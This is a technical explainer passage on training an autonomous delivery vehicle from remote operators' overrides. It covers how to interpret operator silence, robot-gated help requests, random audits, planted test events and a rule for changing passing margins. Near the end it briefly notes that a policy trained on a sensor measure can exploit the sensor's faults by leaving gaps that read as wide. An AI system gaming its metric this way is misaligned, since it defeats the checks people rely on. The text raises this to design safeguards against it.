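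The number of calls a remote operator has to answer might serve as a variable that affects only her attention. Suppose the call system assigns calls at random, and she overrides 3% of passes on busy shifts and 9% on quiet ones. If calls change only her attention, she watches three times as many passes on quiet shifts. The override rates determine only this ratio, so she could be watching 20% of passes on busy shifts and 60% on quiet ones, or 10% and 30%. But she can't watch more than 100% of passes on quiet shifts, so she would override at least 9% if she watched every pass.

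The assumption may fail if she is on the phone and an override would interrupt the call. In MILE's terms, the calls would then both raise c and lower her attention.

#### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier when only one class has labels. In override data, the passes an operator rejected are labelled, and silent passes could belong to either class. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) describes a naive approach that treats every unlabelled example as negative, which here means counting every silent pass as approved.

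*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) gives a loss that corrects for the mixture. For the van, let g be the predicted probability that a watching operator would override a pass, and let η be the true share of such passes. The loss is

η × mean over overridden passes of [−ln g]

\+ mean over all passes of [−ln(1 − g)]

− η × mean over overridden passes of [−ln(1 − g)]

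The middle line treats every pass as acceptable, and the last line removes the share that is unacceptable. The half-metre group contains 24% of the overrides (12 of 50) and 10% of the passes (100 of 1,000). With η at 16.7%, the loss for that group is lowest when g is 0.167 × 0.24/0.1, or 40%, which matches the table's figure for an attention rate of 0.3.

The match is expected because η is another form of the attention rate. The original study set η to 0.5 by hand, which for this record would mean that operators watched only 10% of passes. The method also assumes that the overridden passes are a representative sample of all objectionable passes, which is false if operators mostly notice the jerky ones.

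A flexible network can lower this loss by memorising the 50 overridden passes. As g approaches 1 for those passes, the last line falls without limit, even if the network has learned nothing about other passes. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* refers to a non-negative version of the method that reduces this overfitting.

#### Whether anyone has tried this on overrides

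No published study appears to apply any of these methods to operator overrides, although relevant work in a neighbouring field could easily use other terms. The nearest example is *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), which infers safety constraints for robots. It treats an expert's demonstrations as known to be safe and the policy's own runs as unlabelled. An override record has the opposite kind of label, since it identifies unacceptable behaviour.

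| Method | What the engineer needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the attention rate | The attention rate for each kind of pass | Operators watch good and bad passes equally often |
| Weight watched passes | A record of which passes they watched | Watched and unwatched passes of the same kind are alike |
| Selection model | Something that changes attention but not standards | It affects overrides only through attention |
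| Positive-unlabelled learning | The true share of objectionable passes | Overridden passes are typical of all objectionable ones |

### When to leave silent steps unlabelled

A corrected label is the probability that a watching operator would have overridden the step. For a silent pass at half a metre, it is 20% if the operator's attention rate was 0.4, 32% if it was 0.3 and 55% if it was 0.2. The engineer can train one policy with the highest plausible attention rate and another with the lowest, then compare how closely they pass. If the distances are similar, the uncertainty about attention matters little. If one policy passes much closer, the label depends on an attention rate that the engineer doesn't know, and it is safer to leave the silent steps unlabelled.

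Leaving a missing override unlabeled is also safer if nobody has measured operators' attention, if operators never watch some kinds of road, or if a wrong label could lead to serious injury.

The main drawback of discarding every silent pass is the loss of data, because only the 50 overrides remain out of 1,000 passes. HG-DAgger learned to weave from a sample like that, and a learner with only objections and no examples of acceptable passes might learn to stop behind every van. An engineer who knows which 300 passes the operators watched can keep the labels on the 250 silent ones among them and discard 700 passes instead of 950.

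Training also has to determine what the policy does where there are no labels. One method, RIFT from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, penalises departures from the prior policy, but this can preserve close passes that nobody objected to.

Another answer is to borrow labels from similar situations. Faulkner and colleagues' method limits an unwatched robot to actions that people have approved, so it gives the robot no guidance in situations where they have approved nothing. *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) proposes two ways to choose actions in those situations that resemble approved ones. For the delivery vehicle, a watched pass by a parked van could guide an unwatched pass by a parked lorry, as long as the measure of similarity includes how far the lorry's mirrors stick out.

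## Gathering evidence that does not depend on overrides

An engineer who has no good estimate of operators' attention, or who wants to know about a margin that nobody has judged, needs evidence from outside the override log. The machine can request help, people can review passes afterwards, and the company can plant test events, measure the passes directly or require operators to approve them.

### Letting the machine ask

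In robot-gated learning, the operator can do other work until the robot requests help, so nobody has to interpret her silence between requests. But the robot has to detect when it needs help.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ from a reference driver's by more than a set amount. If so, the reference driver takes over, and only those situations go into the training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer of the reference driver's actions than DAgger did, and its car crashed less. The reference driver was a program with access to the simulator's true state, so it was always available to take over.

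A person needs time to stop what she is doing and take in the scene before she takes over, and *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) counts that time. If each switch of control takes L units and each action takes one, ten takeovers of two actions take 20L + 20 units, while two takeovers of ten actions take 4L + 20. When L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40 units. LazyDAgger therefore uses a stricter threshold for handing control back than for asking the person to take over, which makes takeovers fewer and longer. On three simulated walking and running robots, it switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average. It also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the learner sees more situations, but an engineer should leave out the noise when the operator is steering past a van.

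LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while it waits, but a vehicle in traffic often can't. If a remote operator needs six seconds to understand the scene, a vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second has to send its request at least 48 metres before the van, or stop.

#### Asking about novelty and risk

A small difference in steering beside a van may matter more than a large one on an empty road. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the predicted difference with two tests, and the robot asks for help if either score is high enough.

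The novelty test, like the doubt in HG-DAgger, measures how much the actions proposed by five networks vary. The risk test uses another network, Q, which estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting slightly less:

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

The supervisor sets a budget, such as asking at 1% of steps, and the program works out the thresholds. With 10,000 recorded steps, it puts the risk threshold just below the 100 highest risk scores, and does the same for novelty. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a cylinder, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. Dropping either the risk test or the novelty test reduced that to 49.

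Ten people then supervised three simulated robots doing the same task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots continuously. The table gives averages per person over 350 time steps.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
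| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People placed more rings when ThriftyDAgger alerted them than when they only watched. The study was small, and dropping a ring harms nobody, but the result suggests that continuously watching several robots is a poor use of a person's time.

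The two tests would miss the most important case here, in which the delivery vehicle has already learned to pass vans at 30 centimetres. Novelty is low because the situation is familiar and the five networks agree, and risk is low because the delivery succeeds, so the vehicle doesn't request human input. An engineer could define the goal as passing the van with at least a metre to spare, but someone would have to choose that distance.

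The budget also has a weakness, because the thresholds depend on how each step ranks among the policy's own past steps. If the policy becomes riskier everywhere, the risk threshold eventually rises too, and the vehicle makes requests no more often than before.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) reports the opposite fault in ThriftyDAgger, which often asked for help during runs that were going well. The paper's own method uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress from video, and asks for help when progress drops sharply or stalls. After two rounds of training, it outperformed ThriftyDAgger on three of four real robot-arm tasks, with 20 test runs per task. However, it can ask several seconds late because it has to see a failure first. Li and colleagues say this limits its use where the stakes are high. The method may also fail to ask for help during a fast, close pass,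 because that looks like excellent progress.

#### Learning when to ask from overrides

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes AIM, a method for a machine to learn when a human would have stepped in. An expert watches the machine's first one or two runs and overrides it whenever they see fit. AIM then trains a network to score the expert's action −1 and the machine's action +1 if the two differ enough. Training also passes scores back from later steps to earlier ones, so the machine can ask for help before trouble arrives. It asks when a score is among the highest 5%.

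With the same amount of expert involvement, AIM's simulated car completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert was a trained program that took over whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. Cai and colleagues did not run a study with people, and they assumed that the expert behaves correctly.

AIM could therefore copy a complacent operator's threshold, though this is an inference that nobody in that study tested. Suppose the operator in the first runs takes over only at 0.4 metres from a van. The high scores would cluster at or just before 0.4 metres, so the vehicle would make most of its requests there and few on passes at 0.7 metres. Her later answers would add data mainly from places where the vehicle already makes requests. The remedy takes little effort because it involves only one or two runs. The company can put two rested people in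 the vehicle for those runs and give them nothing else to do.

### Reviewing silent passes at random

A random audit works even if neither the operator nor the machine noticed anything wrong. The engineer draws silent passes from the log by lottery, and a reviewer watches each recording and judges whether the pass was acceptable. If a share p of silent passes is unacceptable, the chance that n reviews include at least one of them is

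P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, 300 reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and they take five hours at a minute each. If p is 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 reviews, or fifty hours.

The lottery should draw whole passes rather than individual steps. Neighbouring steps are almost the same, so three hundred steps from ten passes amount to little more than ten pieces of evidence. Reviewers also can't tell much from one bad pass about how many there are. If they reject 3 of 300 passes, the true share of bad passes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

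Reviewers can miss bad passes and reject good ones. If they recognise only 70% of bad passes, 300 reviews have an 88% chance of finding one instead of 95%, and the engineer needs 427 reviews to get back to 95%. If they wrongly reject 1% of good passes, they will reject about three in 300 even when every pass was good. A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's verdict, should check every rejected pass and a sample of the accepted ones.

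#### Looking harder at narrow passes

Reviewers who watch a random sample of passes spend most of their time on wide, uneventful ones. The 1,000 passes in the earlier table include 950 silent ones, with 88 at half a metre, 276 at 0.8 metres and 586 at 1.2 metres. The engineer could have reviewers watch all 88 of the closest, plus 100 drawn at random from each of the other two groups. Suppose they reject 30, 15 and 5 respectively. Each rejection at 0.8 metres stands for 2.76 passes and each one at 1.2 metres for 5.86, so the estimate is 30 + 41 + 29, or about 100 bad passes among the 950, which is 11%. Without the weights, the engineer would count 50 rejections in 288 reviewed passes and report 17%.

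Targeting works only for dangers the engineer thought of. If the sensor does not detect mirrors, some of the passes it records as 1.2 metres are closer than that, and reviews aimed at small recorded margins will mostly skip them. Part of the sample should always come from the whole log.

### Planting test events

Airports have long tested whether baggage screeners notice threats that almost never appear. A program projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real baggage, records whether the screener spots them and shows her the result straight afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum.

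That 88% applies to projected threats, and real ones may be harder to find. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, they judged about a third artificial-looking or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may learn to look for flaws in the projection instead of for weapons.

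Planted targets can also change how people search. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. Adding displays with a known target, and pointing it out afterwards, raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms.

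The benefit didn't spread to other targets. When people searched for both T and O and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding the O. When one letter was planted more often than the other, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common letter. In two of the experiments, people also took 5% to 8% longer to answer that no target was there. If a company plants only close passes by vans, its operators may get better at noticing those but not at noticing a cyclist.

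#### Why the vehicle should be standing still

An X-ray image of a bag can't physically hurt anyone, but planting a hazard on a moving vehicle is dangerous whether the hazard is real or simulated. If the vehicle actually passes too close, the test creates the danger it is supposed to detect. A false hazard on a remote operator's screen may make her brake hard in front of real traffic, and it may hide a real hazard.

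The test should therefore use a simulator or a replay. While the vehicle waits at a loading bay with its brakes on, the operator's screen can show a recorded approach to a van, with her controls disconnected from the wheels. The replay has to end when she reacts, since the recording can't respond to her steering. It should also start without notice and look like ordinary driving, because the engineer wants to know how she usually reacts, not how well she can react when she expects a test.

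Suppose an operator overrides 24 of 40 planted bad passes. Her *catch rate* is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The rate depends on both her attention and her willingness to act. At that rate she lets 40% of bad passes through, so the absence of an override multiplies the odds that a pass was acceptable by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the tests themselves keep her alert, the rate holds only while they continue.

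Planting is easiest in the audit, where the engineer can mix known bad passes of several kinds into the queue. Reviewers who see one bad pass in a hundred have the same problem as the students, and the planted passes should help them find the real ones. They also let the engineer measure how many bad passes the reviewers miss.

### Measuring the passes directly

The vehicle's sensors record every pass, so the engineer can measure each pass without asking anyone. Choosing measures that capture the danger is difficult.

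*Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the vehicle's speed towards it. A vehicle 12 metres behind a stopped van and travelling towards it at 6 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Once the vehicle's path runs alongside the van, the time to collision is infinite, even with a gap of 10 centimetres, so the engineer needs the gap and the speed for a parallel pass.

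Near misses and alarms happen more often than crashes, so they show a change sooner. The engineer should define a near miss before looking at the data, perhaps as any gap below 0.4 metres at more than walking pace. As with Waymo's Critic, an alarm is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the controller.

An engineer can also estimate how dangerous a pass was even when nothing happened. Suppose the vehicle's sideways position is normally distributed around its planned path, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. With a planned gap of 20 centimetres, it would touch the van about once in 44 passes. At 30 centimetres, that falls to once in 740, and at half a metre to once in 3.5 million. Large errors are probably more common than a normal distribution predicts, which would make the last figure far too optimistic. The first two are still enough to reject the pass at 30 centimetres,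 whether or not an operator was watching.

Replay tests what would have happened without a takeover. In the van record, the operator steered left at 2.5 seconds, with 0.4 metres of clearance. A simulation can start from that row with the policy in control. If the simulated vehicle hits the mirror, her override prevented a collision. If it straightens up at 0.35 metres, the override did not prevent one, although she may still have been right to object. Replay is fairly reliable with a parked van but much less so with people. A recorded cyclist who slowed down because the operator swerved will slow down in the simulation too, even if the simulated vehicle never swerves.

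Someone still has to decide how close is too close, because none of these measures sets that limit. Training a policy on a measure can also teach it to exploit the measure's faults. If a sensor does not detect mirrors, a policy rewarded for that sensor's readings can leave a narrow gap that the sensor records as wide. The engineer should keep at least one measure out of training and use it only to check the policy.

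### Requiring operators to approve

An engineer could count a pass as acceptable only if the operator pressed a button to approve it. If the operator was reading a message instead of watching, the pass would go unlabeled, whereas the usual method would wrongly record it as approved.

But people can press a button without having looked properly. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, participants had to respond to every display, so they had to press a button even to report "nothing there". When no extra targets were planted, they missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked at the target. If operators approved 32% of bad passes and nearly all good ones, each approval would multiply the odds that a pass was acceptable by about 3, far below the factor of 20 for a reliable observer.

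These students searched imperfectly, but an operator who presses the button two hundred times a shift may start approving out of habit, which could make her approvals even weaker evidence. The engineer can check for this in the timing. If the operator approves passes before the vehicle reaches the van, or always after the same third of a second, she is probably responding to the prompt rather than the pass. Planting bad passes gives a firmer answer. If she approves nine out of ten of them, an approval multiplies the odds that a pass was good by at most 1.1.

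Frequent prompts also take the operator's eyes off the road. It is better to wait until the vehicle has stopped and then have her review recordings of a few randomly chosen passes, as a small audit.

### A rule for changing the margin

These sources of evidence can feed a proposed rule that treats wider and narrower margins differently. The rule still needs testing on a real fleet.

1. An override may widen the margin at once.
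2. Silence alone may not narrow it.
3. Narrowing requires an audit of passes at the new margin and a measured catch rate for the operators who will supervise it.
4. Engineers release a narrower margin in stages and decide in advance what will reverse it.

Neither discarding silent steps nor penalising departures from the prior policy is enough to enforce the second part, because a reward for speed can still narrow the margin over repeated rounds. The engineer should therefore set a minimum margin in a separate program that checks every planned path and that retraining cannot access.

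Here is how the rule might work for the delivery vehicle:

| Time | What happens | Minimum margin |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The operator takes the wheel at 0.4 m and says afterwards that 0.7 m was already too close | 0.9 m |
| Weeks 1 to 8 | 2,000 passes without an override | 0.9 m |
| Week 9 | Engineers propose 0.8 m, reviewers reject none of 373 replayed passes, and operators catch 24 of 40 planted ones | 0.9 m |
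| Week 10 | The company tries the new margin on 5% of passes | 0.8 m for those, 0.9 m for the rest |
| Week 11 | A van door opens during one of the trial passes and the vehicle only just misses it | 0.9 m |

On the first day, the engineers choose 0.9 metres because it is the next wider margin in the record. Over the next eight weeks, a method that counts silence as approval would collect 2,000 labels in favour of whatever the vehicle was doing, whereas nothing changes under this rule.

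For the audit in week 9, the engineers pick 373 real passes at random and replay them in simulation with the vehicle at 0.8 metres. If 1% of the passes were unacceptable and reviewers recognised 80% of those, the reviewers would have a 95% chance of rejecting at least one.

The catch rate matters because operators are the safeguard during the trial. Suppose the 5% trial covers 500 passes, each with a 1% chance of being unacceptable. Operators with a catch rate of 60% would have a 95% chance of overriding at least once. If their catch rate were 10%, that chance would be 39%, and a week without overrides would be very weak evidence that the controller's passes were acceptable.

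In week 11 the company goes back to 0.9 metres on the day of the near miss, without waiting to find out whether it was bad luck. The engineers can propose 0.8 metres again later, perhaps only at walking pace.

The rule doesn't help if the first margin was already too narrow, because inattentive operators won't override and so nothing will widen it. Random audits therefore have to continue even when nobody is proposing a change.

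#### Would this make controllers too cautious?

Overrides take much less effort than audits, so margins could gradually widen for years under this rule. Operators also override for poor reasons, such as impatience or a preference for another route. After enough of these overrides, the vehicle might wait behind every van until the oncoming lane was clear, and drivers stuck behind it might start overtaking in dangerous places.

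The 373 reviews needed to narrow the margin take about six hours at a minute each, which a company can spare if the wide margin really is slowing it down. The company can also treat the widening after a single override as temporary and have someone review the recording within a week. If a replay shows that the override was needless and two reviewers agree, the company restores the earlier margin, because it had already passed an audit. A margin that never passed one has to go through the full procedure.

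The objection is right about cases where wider isn't safer. On a narrow street, moving an extra 30 centimetres away from the van may put the vehicle in the path of a bus. There, an override should make the vehicle slow down or wait, and the engineer has to check the distance on both sides. The rule may not work at all for a heating controller, since a warmer room isn't automatically safer. The asymmetry makes sense only where people can say in advance which direction is more dangerous.
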